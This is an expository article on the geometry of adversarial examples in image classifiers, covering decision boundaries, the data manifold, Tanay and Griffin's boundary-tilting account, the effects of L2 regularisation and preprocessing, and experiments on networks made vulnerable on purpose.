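# Boundary Tilting and Dimpled Manifolds: How Decision Boundaries Meet the Data Manifold in Adversarial Examples

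## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberately chosen change, called an adversarial perturbation, that makes a classifier err but would not change a person's answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, where a neural network labels a photograph correctly but gives a different label to a copy that looks the same. Geometric explanations start from the decision boundary, which is the surface in the space of all possible images where the classifier switches from one label to another, and from how close that boundary runs to natural images. The two best known are boundary tilting, in which the boundary leans toward the data, and the dimpled manifold model, in which training draws the boundary up against the data and then bends it slightly around the training examples.

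Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They trained small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. One of these networks misread only 1.64% of the test digits, yet for every digit in the training set they found a change that made it wrong. These changes averaged 0.058 per pixel. Random noise caused far fewer errors in the same network, with none at 0.1 per pixel and 5% at 0.3.

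Larger networks have the same weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a standard network that correctly classifies 94.78% of test images on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy falls to zero if an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the adversarial examples paradox, in which the classes seem well separated yet every image is very close to an image of another class. Both can hold because test accuracy counts errors on natural images, whereas an attack searches all inputs within a small radius of them, and nearly all of those inputs are images that no camera would produce.

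### Measuring the step to the boundary

An image made of D numbers is a point in a D-dimensional space. D, the ambient dimension, is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, which has three colour values per pixel. A two-class classifier computes a score f(x) for an input x and chooses one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0. With more than two classes, f can be the difference between two classes' scores.

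Most work measures a perturbation's size with one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The same change can have very different sizes under the two norms. For example, shifting every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L∞ size of about 0.031 and an L2 size of about 1.74. Neither norm matches human vision exactly. Tanay and Griffin point out that changing one corner pixel has the same L∞ size as changing the whole picture by the same amount, though the two changes look very different.

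How far is an image from the boundary? The input gradient ∇f(x) gives the direction and rate of the score's fastest change as the input changes. For a small step r, the new score is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)·r. The shortest step that brings this to zero runs straight along the gradient, and its L2 length is

distance ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖.

For a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the formula is exact. For a curved score it is only an estimate. For example, f(x) = x² − 1 has a boundary at x = 1. From x = 3 the formula gives 8/6, or 1.33, while the true distance is 2. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore takes the estimated step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again until the label changes. The same reasoning applies to L∞ size, but the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's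 entries.

Their method can miss the shortest route to the boundary, so the distance it finds is an upper limit. Even these upper limits were small for photographs. The average perturbation was 2% to 3% of the image's own L2 length on two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.2% to 0.3% on two networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection. Perturbations were relatively larger for the handwritten digits in MNIST, averaging 11% and 20% of the image's length.

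The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) starts from a size limit ε and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit and works with the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Each step changes every coordinate by a fixed amount α, up or down according to the sign of the loss's gradient, and then pulls any coordinate that has strayed too far back inside the limit:

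xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ).

In the PGD update, Π projects the perturbed image back to within ε of the original. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together. This is decent evidence that the attack does not depend on a lucky start, though a perturbation with a higher loss could still exist. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

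Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a limit on perturbation size. Salvatore and colleagues note that any reported figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a stronger attack may exist.

### The data manifold

A curve in three-dimensional space is one-dimensional, however it twists, and the surface of a ball is two-dimensional. Mathematicians call such shapes manifolds. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the data have coordinates.

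*The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses image sets that lie on low-dimensional manifolds by construction. One set shows simple shapes, such as a square or a heart, in 64 × 64 pixels. Each picture has D = 4,096 coordinates, but for a given shape, four numbers determine the picture: size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The intrinsic dimension d is therefore 4, and the codimension D − d is 4,092.

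Each point of a manifold has d tangent directions, along which a very small step stays on the manifold, and D − d perpendicular directions, which lead off it. Turning the square by a fraction of a degree is an on-manifold change, while adding a faint speckle that no combination of size, angle and position could produce is an off-manifold change. In this example, there are about a thousand times as many independent off-manifold changes as on-manifold ones.

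Nobody has such a list of controls for real photographs. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the hypothesis as controversial for natural images and repeats two observations in its favour. Each image has close neighbours that one can reach by ordinary transformations, such as changing the brightness. Pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture, so natural images must occupy a very small part of the space of possible images.

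Estimating d from a finite sample is a statistical problem of its own. Most methods use the distances between neighbouring data points. On a d-dimensional surface, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside it by about 2 to the power d, so the ratios between the distances to the first few neighbours reveal d. Local principal component analysis (PCA) instead counts the directions in which a point's neighbours vary appreciably. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, obtained these estimates:

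| Dataset | Input coordinates | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood (5 neighbours) | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.36 | 14.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.66 | 31.65 |

In the local PCA column, photographs have a lower intrinsic dimension than digits, which is hard to believe. The two distance-based columns fit better with other work. Pope and colleagues, using maximum likelihood with 3 to 20 neighbours, put MNIST at 7 to 13 dimensions, CIFAR-10 at 13 to 26, and ImageNet at 26 to 43 out of 150,528 pixel dimensions. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) estimate the dimensions of single classes, and get 12 to 20 for two MNIST digits and 16 to 34 for CIFAR-10's birds and cats.

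These figures may well be too low. Pope and colleagues checked their method on artificial dog pictures from an image generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten. That is little evidence that the method would recognise a hundred dimensions, and distance-based estimates are known to be too low when the true dimension is high. A newer approach uses diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proved that when the noise is slight, the correction such a model makes points straight back at the manifold. Enough corrections around one image therefore map out the directions perpendicular to the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is d. This method gives estimates of between 66 and 152 dimensions for the MNIST digits, depending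 on the digit.

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST digits still disagree. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to the digit 1 and obtained values from 8 to 85, though seven of the eight were below 16. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites networks that compress MNIST digits to ten numbers or fewer and rebuild them accurately. Estimates also vary with image resolution. A diffusion-based estimate in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives 97 dimensions for MNIST at full size and about 30 when the images are shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels. Perhaps the diffusion methods count fine variation along the edges of pen strokes that the compressing networks discard.

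For adversarial examples, though, the codimension matters more than d itself, and it is large under every estimate. The highest estimate for MNIST still leaves 784 − 152 = 632 perpendicular directions. The CIFAR-10 estimates above leave more than 3,000, and about 2,700 would remain even if those estimates were all ten times too low.

### Two boundaries that agree on the data

An example in the plane shows why those extra directions matter. Suppose all data lie on the horizontal axis, with one class between −3 and −1 and the other between 1 and 3. The intrinsic dimension is 1, the ambient dimension is 2 and the codimension is 1.

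Consider two linear scores:

- f(x) = x₁, whose boundary is the vertical axis, perpendicular to the line of data.
- g(x) = x₁ + 20x₂, whose boundary crosses the data line at the same place but at an angle of less than 3 degrees, so that it runs almost parallel to the data.

On the data x₂ is zero, so f and g give every point the same score. Both classify perfectly, and their results would be identical on any test set drawn from the line. The data point (2, 0) is at distance |2| / 1 = 2 from the first boundary. The second weight vector, (1, 20), has length √401, or about 20.02, so the point's distance to the second boundary is 2 / 20.02, or about 0.1, which is about one twentieth of its distance to the first.

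The shortest step also differs in direction. Under f, the point moves along the data line to the midpoint between the classes, where a person might also hesitate. Under g, it moves almost straight off the line, to about (1.995, −0.0998), and a person who judges by position along the line would see no reason to change the answer. Haldar and colleagues draw a similar picture with line segments in the plane. They interpret it to mean that training fixes the boundary only where there are data, and that elsewhere the boundary is an extrapolation that need not match human judgement.

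In the plane, bringing the boundary close required a large weight, 20. With more perpendicular directions, small weights suffice. If the data line has 783 perpendicular coordinates, as it would in an MNIST-sized space, and each has a weight of just 1, the weight vector has length √784 = 28. The L2 distance from the same data point to the boundary is then 2/28, or about 0.07, and the shortest step across changes no coordinate by more than 0.003. A random step of that length would almost certainly fail to cross, because a random direction in 784 dimensions typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given line. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw when they compared noise with deliberate perturbations.

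### The first explanations: pockets and linearity

The earliest proposal, by Szegedy and colleagues, described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. It did not mention the direction of the boundary. They compared these inputs to the rational numbers, which have probability zero among the reals yet lie arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin later turned the comparison into an explicit classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, correctly for irrational numbers and wrongly for rational ones. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test, even though there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every test point.

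The pocket explanation shows that high accuracy and ubiquitous errors can coexist, but not why training would produce such pockets. Szegedy and colleagues offered it only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur. One of their own results also fits it poorly. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained a network on each half. Perturbations built against the first network, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, made the second misclassify 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If the pockets were accidents of each network's complicated shape, two networks trained on different images should not share so many.

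Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for nearly the opposite: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Digital images usually store 8 bits per colour value, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every value changes by less than that precision. But consider a linear score with weights w and a perturbation η:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

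If no coordinate may change by more than ε, the perturbation that raises the score most is η = ε·sign(w), which moves every coordinate in the direction that raises the score. Reversing the sign lowers the score by the same amount. With n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn. This grows with n even though ε is fixed, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. For ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score shifts by 0.8 on an MNIST-sized input and by 150 on an ImageNet-sized one.

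The argument led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss's gradient. For a linear classifier, this is the best possible attack. With ε = 0.25, it increased the error rate of a linear model classifying 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. It also worked on nonlinear networks, and one MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence for their argument was that a method derived from linearity succeeded so broadly.

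They also tested the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets by moving an image steadily along the attack direction. The wrong answers filled one continuous stretch instead of appearing at scattered points. On this view, the direction matters more than the exact location, and perturbations carry over between models because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified the same adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. With a deliberately non-linear model in place of the linear classifier, the figure was 54.3%, so linearity explains much of the agreement but not all of it.

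The linear explanation was widely accepted for some years, although Tanay and Griffin disputed its dependence on dimension, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that networks are not linear along the attack direction. Goodfellow and colleagues also observed that the models they studied behaved sensibly only on a thin manifold around the training data and gave confident, wrong answers almost everywhere else in the input space. This observation does not depend on linearity being the cause of adversarial examples.

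## How tilting a linear boundary creates adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting in reply to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. They agreed that a classifier with a flat boundary can have adversarial examples, but denied that a flat boundary in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce them. In their account, vulnerability depends on the boundary's angle. A linear classifier becomes vulnerable when its boundary tilts toward a direction in which the data hardly vary, because this brings the boundary close to the data while almost every image stays on its own side. For linear classifiers, this follows from geometry. They also conjectured that deep networks are vulnerable for a similar reason, overfitting, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

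### The case against the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument rests on the shift εmn, which grows with the number of pixels n. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score w·x is also a sum over those n pixels. If typical pixel values and weights stay the same as pixels are added, the score grows in proportion to n too, so the perturbation's effect relative to the score does not change. A shift of 150 on an ImageNet-sized input is no more likely to change the classification than a shift of 0.8 on an MNIST-sized one if the scores are also about 190 times larger.

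They tested this on the 3s and 7s of MNIST, at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged by interpolation to 200 × 200, which is 51 times as many pixels. After adding a little random noise to both sets of images, they trained a support vector machine (SVM) on each. An SVM is a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of the test digits. Raising that to 99% took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. But the large images also have a greater L2 length, because it is summed over more pixels. Spread evenly over the pixels, the two perturbations are 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, and they look equally conspicuous.

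Some linear classifiers with many inputs have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 × 100 images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, including on new images, with weights near zero on the left and nearly uniform on the right. The only efficient way to change the classification is to brighten or darken the whole right half by about half the full range of brightness. At the boundary the right half is grey, and a person would be undecided too. Past the boundary, the image belongs to the other class. They admitted that the example is artificial, but the linear explanation doesn't predict that this classifier is safe and that others are not.

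Their last objection was that the linear classifiers in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments have a different weakness from deep networks. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is clearly visible and looks roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, are too faint to see and look like random speckle. An explanation of the linear classifier's weakness therefore does not obviously apply to deep networks.

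The argument about dimension assumes that the pixels' contributions to the score mostly add up, as they do when the weights resemble the difference between two digits. But if the weights have random signs, these contributions largely cancel and the score grows only like √n. An attacker chooses the sign of every change, so the effects of the changes all add up and their total grows like n. Vulnerability therefore grows like √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves such a result for many standard networks at initialisation, when their weights are still random.

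Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can remove this effect. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels across to 56, 84 and 112. Without regularisation, the damage done by an attack of fixed size grew roughly as the theory predicts. With a suitable amount of weight decay, a linear classifier's accuracy under attack stayed between 96% and 100% of its value at the original size. A small network with two hidden layers behaved similarly. Its accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% at 28 pixels to 47.6% at 84 without weight decay, but was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels with it. They concluded that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with input dimension.

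Enlarging a digit adds pixels but almost no new detail, so we may not learn much about photographs from these experiments. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes. Across many kinds of network, including some built to be robust, images with higher resolution needed smaller perturbations for a given success rate, even per pixel. They did not determine whether geometry or network design is responsible. High dimension therefore seems to accompany vulnerability in practice, though Tanay and Griffin were right that it does not cause vulnerability by itself.

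### Mirror images and the deviation angle

To say how vulnerable a linear classifier is, Tanay and Griffin needed a measure that works for large perturbations as well as tiny ones. Let c be the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let c₀ be its offset. The score d(x) = c·x + c₀ is then the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. A step straight through the boundary, twice as long as the distance to it, reaches the mirror image,

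m(x) = x − 2 d(x) c,

which lies equally far away on the other side. The classifier is as confident about the mirror image as it was about the original, but gives the opposite answer.

If the mirror image looks like a real member of the other class, the classifier is right to change its answer. In the black-and-white problem, for example, the mirror image of a picture with a black right half has a white right half. Tanay and Griffin count a boundary as free of adversarial examples only if mirroring turns each class exactly into the other, which real classes of images are unlikely to satisfy.

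They therefore defined a graded measure, the adversarial strength, using the mean images i and j of the two classes:

strength = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

The strength is zero when the reflection of one mean coincides with the other mean. It approaches 90 degrees when the reflection is very close to the original mean, because a small change to a typical image is then enough to make the classifier switch classes with high confidence.

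The nearest-centroid classifier assigns an image to the class whose mean is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two means at the midpoint and at a right angle, so its adversarial strength is zero. The classifier's weight vector b points from i to j and also has length 1. The deviation angle δ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector c and b.

If the classifier's boundary also passes through the midpoint, its adversarial strength is exactly δ. Write 2a for the distance between the means.

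1. The midpoint lies a distance a from i in the direction b. Only the part of that displacement along c counts toward reaching the boundary, so i is a·cos δ from the boundary.
2. The mirror image m(i) is twice as far from i, at 2a·cos δ in the direction c.
3. In the triangle formed by i, j and m(i), the side from i to j has length 2a, the side from i to m(i) has length 2a·cos δ, and the angle between them is δ. This makes it a right triangle with its right angle at m(i), so the third side, from j to m(i), has length 2a·sin δ.
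4. The ratio in the definition is sin δ / cos δ = tan δ, and its arctangent is δ.

If the boundary does not pass through the midpoint between the class means, the two classes have different strengths. Shifting the boundary toward one class's mean pushes that class's strength toward 90 degrees whatever the deviation angle, but the boundary would also start to misclassify that class. For a centred boundary, the deviation angle δ alone determines the strength of both classes, and the distance from each class mean to the boundary is a·cos δ. At 60 degrees, the boundary is half as far from the class means as the nearest-centroid boundary is, and at 84 degrees about a tenth as far.

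Images in a class scatter around their mean, and many lie more than one standard deviation closer to the boundary than the mean does. A good classifier must still get some of these right, so the mean must be more than one standard deviation from the boundary, measured along the weight vector c. Strong adversarial examples also require the boundary to be close to the means, so the data must hardly vary along c.

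### Tilting the boundary almost for free

Suppose that someone tilts a boundary toward a direction z in which the data have little variance. Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt by the inclination, the angle by which the weight vector leans toward z: zero if z has no weight, and 90 degrees if nothing else has any. They then asked what share of the data changes label when the inclination goes from θ₁ to θ₂. For a cloud of data with a normal distribution centred on the boundary, the answer is

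rate of change = (1/π) · [ arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁) ], with r = √(v_z / v_⊥).

Here v_z is the variance along z, and v_⊥ is the variance along the rest of the original weight vector. If the variances are equal, r is 1 and the formula reduces to (θ₂ − θ₁)/π, the share of a round cloud that lies between the old and new boundaries. When the data vary less along z, the cloud is flatter. This multiplies the tangent of each angle by r, so fewer points lie between the boundaries.

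In Tanay and Griffin's example, the variances are 1 and 10⁻⁶, so the data spread a thousandth as far along z as across the boundary, and r = 0.001. The boundary's inclination goes from 9° to 81°, or 10% to 90% of a right angle. Since tan 9° is 0.158 and tan 81° is 6.314, the share of labels that change is about (0.00631 − 0.00016)/π, or 0.2%. Even if every changed label were a new mistake, accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

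The distance to the boundary changes far more. If z is perpendicular to the line joining the class means, the means' distance from the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the inclination. The tilt therefore divides this distance by cos 9° / cos 81°, or about 6.3. Tilting further, to 99% of a right angle, brings the means 63 times closer than at the start but raises the share of changed labels to about 2%. The true share is probably lower, because the formula assumes that data are densest at the boundary, whereas well-separated classes leave a gap there.

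If the data do not vary along z at all, tilting the boundary along z does not change how it classifies them, as with the two boundaries in the plane that agreed on every data point. Tanay and Griffin conclude more generally that, as long as the data have directions of low variance, for any linear boundary there is a tilted one that classifies the data equally well, or almost as well, and has adversarial examples of any strength below the maximum. This result concerns which classifiers exist and does not imply that training would choose a tilted one. It does imply that if training did, test accuracy alone would not reveal it.

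### Three types of adversarial example

To separate useful tilting from useless tilting, Tanay and Griffin plotted linear classifiers by deviation angle and error rate. The nearest-centroid classifier has a deviation of zero but usually not the lowest possible error, since the best way to tell two classes apart need not run along the line between their means. Some deviation therefore buys accuracy. They called the classifier that reaches the lowest achievable error with the smallest deviation the label boundary. Beyond its angle, further deviation buys nothing. This gives three types:

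- Type 0 adversarial examples affect the nearest-centroid classifier itself. They occur whenever the two classes are not exact mirror images of each other.
- Type 1 adversarial examples affect classifiers whose deviation is no greater than that of the label boundary. For the best of these classifiers, they are the price of better accuracy.
- Type 2 adversarial examples affect classifiers that deviate further than the label boundary. Some other linear classifier would do at least as well with weaker adversarial examples.

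Only type 2 has no benefit, so one would hope to remove it without losing accuracy. But nobody knows the label boundary's exact angle for real images. Tanay and Griffin noted that it could be large on some problems, which would make type 1 adversarial examples very strong too. Types 0 and 1 both arise because a linear classifier is too simple to capture what distinguishes the classes.

### How overfitting tilts a support vector machine

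Tanay and Griffin attributed suboptimal, tilted boundaries to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data. The usual remedy is regularisation. An SVM with a "hard margin" must classify every training example correctly, while one with a "soft margin" can misclassify some, with a penalty for each error. A lower penalty, C, means stronger regularisation.

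In a noisy version of the black-and-white problem, 5% of the images were replaced with pure noise but kept their labels. The noise images contain no information about their class, so the lowest achievable error on new images is 2.5%. The soft-margin SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of 0.032 of a right angle, or about 3 degrees. The hard-margin SVM had no training errors, but its deviation angle was 0.97 of a right angle, or about 87 degrees. If both boundaries pass midway between the class means, the hard-margin boundary is about 21 times closer to the means than the soft-margin one. The hard-margin SVM's adversarial perturbations were barely visible, fine-grained and meaningless, much like those that fool GoogLeNet, even though the SVM is linear.

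The boundary can tilt this way because the right half of an uncorrupted image is a single flat colour. A pattern of positive and negative weights that sums to zero over that half has no effect on the image's score, but it does affect the score of a noise image. With 5,000 pixels, many such patterns can separate 500 noise images by label. The hard-margin SVM has to separate them, so it widens the gap around these few images even though this leaves the two classes very close together on average. The same weights do not separate new noise images.

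Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the original MNIST 3s and 7s with seven values of C, from 0.00001 to 10. The deviation angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 4 degrees (0.048 of a right angle) under the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees (0.92) under the weakest. If the boundaries were centred, this increase would bring the class means about eight times closer to the boundary. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. For the three largest values of C, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

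They also examined which directions the boundary tilted toward. They split the 783 directions perpendicular to b into 27 groups using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. Under moderate regularisation, the weight vector deviated mainly toward directions of high variance. Once overfitting set in, directions of low variance dominated and the weights began to look like noise. At the value of C with the lowest test error, the classifier used each group roughly in proportion to how much the digits vary along it. None of the SVMs tilted toward directions along which the training images do not vary at all, since these cannot help fit the training data.

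Tilting the boundary along flat directions, in which the training data do not vary, would allow the strongest adversarial examples without reducing accuracy, but it would not help an SVM fit the training data. If overfitting causes the tilting, the boundary should therefore tilt toward directions of small but non-zero variance. Large weights in flat directions would need another explanation, such as random starting values that training never corrected.

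### Why an L2 penalty controls the angle, and when it fails

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, worked out why regularisation affects the angle. The L2 penalty adds a cost that grows with the length of the weight vector w. This looks odd at first, because doubling w does not move the boundary. It does change the loss, however. A linear score equals ‖w‖ times the signed distance to the boundary, so the training loss is an average of

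f( ‖w‖ · y · d(x) ),

where y is +1 or −1 according to the label, and y·d(x) is the distance to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified images. The function f falls as its argument rises. In logistic regression, for example, f(s) = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Take two images, both at distance 1 from the boundary, one classified correctly and the other not. If ‖w‖ is 10, moving the boundary slightly changes the misclassified image's loss about 22,000 times as much as the other's. Training then concentrates on the few images still on the wrong side and tilts the boundary to fit them. If ‖w‖ is 0.1, the ratio is only 1.1. All images then count almost equally, and the loss is lowest when the average distance to the boundary is greatest. For two classes of equal size, that average is

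½ · ‖j − i‖ · cos δ,

which is largest when the deviation angle is zero. A strong L2 penalty keeps ‖w‖ small and so draws the boundary toward the nearest-centroid angle, while a weak one lets ‖w‖ grow and the boundary tilt.

For every pair of MNIST digits, they trained 81 SVMs with different penalties and found the same conflict each time. A weak penalty minimised training error, a strong one maximised the average distance, and test error was lowest in between. How strongly the boundary tilts also depends on how hard the two digits are to tell apart, which they illustrated by comparing the pair 7 and 9 with the pair 0 and 1.

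Robustness gained in this way can reduce accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) revisited Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model of 3s and 7s. They started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 and trained with an L2 penalty. This cut the error under the same fast gradient sign attack from 99% to 59%, but raised the error on unmodified digits from 1.6% to 4%. Many of the remaining errors under attack are arguably not adversarial examples, because the perturbation adds a visible trace of the other digit and some of the resulting images are ambiguous even to people.

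There is an important condition on all this. The L2 penalty measures weights in whatever coordinates the classifier receives, and engineers often rescale these first. In the 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin tried two standard methods on 3s and 7s. Pixelwise normalisation rescales each pixel so that all pixels vary equally, and PCA whitening does the same for each principal component. They then chose the value of C with the best performance and converted the resulting weights back to ordinary pixels:

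| Preprocessing | Test error | Deviation angle (share of a right angle) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 |
| PCA whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 |

Both classifiers were slightly more accurate than the ones trained on raw pixels, and more tilted than any of them. They were more tilted because dividing a component by its standard deviation σ makes a weight of 1 on the rescaled component equal to a weight of 1/σ on the original. If σ is 0.001, a weight that adds very little to the penalty becomes a thousand times larger in pixel terms.

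After normalisation, altering pixels near the edge of the picture, without touching the digit, could change the classifier's answer. After whitening, a perturbation of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to change it. This value was so small because whitening had magnified rounding errors, which appeared as traces of variance in components that should have had none. Ignoring components below some minimum variance would prevent this. The whitened classifier was so sensitive that random noise would also change its answers, yet it performed very well on normal digits.

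These two classifiers also count against the idea that tilting is a symptom of overfitting. Tanay and Griffin rated the adversarial examples for both as strong type 2, but both had low test errors and C had been tuned for performance, so they were not overfitted in the ordinary sense. A boundary can evidently tilt toward low-variance directions without doing worse on new data, because new data also vary little in those directions.

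### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The type 2 adversarial perturbations of overfitted SVMs look faint, fine-grained and without visible meaning, like those of deep networks. Tanay and Griffin conjectured from this resemblance that deep networks also have type 2 adversarial examples, because overfitting causes some non-linear equivalent of boundary tilting. They had run no experiments on deep networks, and they doubted whether anyone knew how to regularise them effectively, or whether it was possible.

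The conjecture claims both that a network's boundary lies close to the data along directions in which natural images hardly vary, and that overfitting puts it there. Because a network's boundary is curved, each image has its own local equivalent of the deviation angle. The score is approximately the length of the input gradient times the distance to the boundary, so the gradient's length takes the place of ‖w‖, and weight decay can limit that length.

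In their 2018 article on L2 regularisation, Tanay and Griffin trained two versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits, one with a weight decay of 0.0001 and the other with 0.1. The heavily regularised version had the lower test error, 1.2% against 1.6%, and its adversarial perturbations were larger and easier to interpret visually. These results are encouraging, but they compared only one image of each digit and did not report robust accuracy. They added that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear, and that a satisfying solution would probably need profoundly new ideas.

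Results on photographs suggest that overfitting is not the main cause of adversarial examples. In 2018, Galloway and colleagues trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. They kept the regularised network small so that it could not memorise its training images. If overfitting were the main cause, this network should have been far more robust than it was. With perturbations limited to less than 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy under the PGD attack by 3 to 6 percentage points, and by 6.8 at most. At 16/255 accuracy was down to about 15%, and at larger limits the network without weight decay did better. Galloway and colleagues still held that most adversarial examples seen in practice are of type 2.

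#### Tilting a trained network on purpose

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, approached the problem from the opposite side. They started with a reasonably robust classifier and asked whether they could make it vulnerable without affecting its performance. For a linear classifier, the recipe is to replace w by

w′ = w + k·u,

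where u is a direction in which the data do not vary. For centred data, this works like the two boundaries in the plane: every natural image keeps its score but gets closer to the boundary as k grows. On the 3s and 7s of MNIST, they took the last principal component as u and raised k from 0 to 100. The error rate stayed at 2.0% while the classifier became more and more sensitive to small changes along u.

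They then applied the idea to a four-layer network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They altered only the first layer, making it respond strongly to 32 patterns along which the training images hardly vary. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool the network, measured over 1,000 test images, fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of 22. Some of the original network's adversarial examples looked like the digit the attacker was aiming for, whereas the altered network's perturbations were tiny and fine-grained.

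Each filter in the first layer of a modern convolutional network covers only a few pixels, which greatly limits this kind of editing. Tanay and colleagues therefore used training instead. They found that such networks readily learn to respond to an imperceptible signal in low-variance directions if some of their training images contain one, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

This is good evidence that the geometry carries over from linear classifiers to networks. Low-variance directions are enough to build a network that is accurate and extremely fragile. Tanay and colleagues also suggested that the share of such directions grows with image resolution, which may partly explain why ImageNet networks are harder to defend. The later finding that attacks get easier at higher resolution fits this. But deliberately tilting a network cannot show that ordinary training tilts it. The SVHN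 network reached 92.0% accuracy through normal training with an L2 penalty, and it was 22 times less sensitive than it could have been at the same accuracy.

#### Networks that generalise well and are still vulnerable

The main objection to the overfitting hypothesis is that some of the most accurate networks are very easy to fool. Galloway and colleagues trained a large network that got 95.9% of CIFAR-10 test images right. Its accuracy fell to 14.9% under a PGD attack that changed each colour value by less than 1% of its range. An overfitted network should do noticeably worse on new images than on its training images, but this network's test accuracy was at most 4.1 percentage points below its training accuracy.

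Galloway and colleagues' main experiment tested batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed mean and spread over each batch of images. Adding it to an eight-layer network for SVHN raised test accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 27% to 10%. This resembles the SVM result, where rescaling during preprocessing also improved accuracy and increased the tilt. However, Galloway and colleagues explained their result differently, arguing that normalisation discards information about how far apart inputs are.

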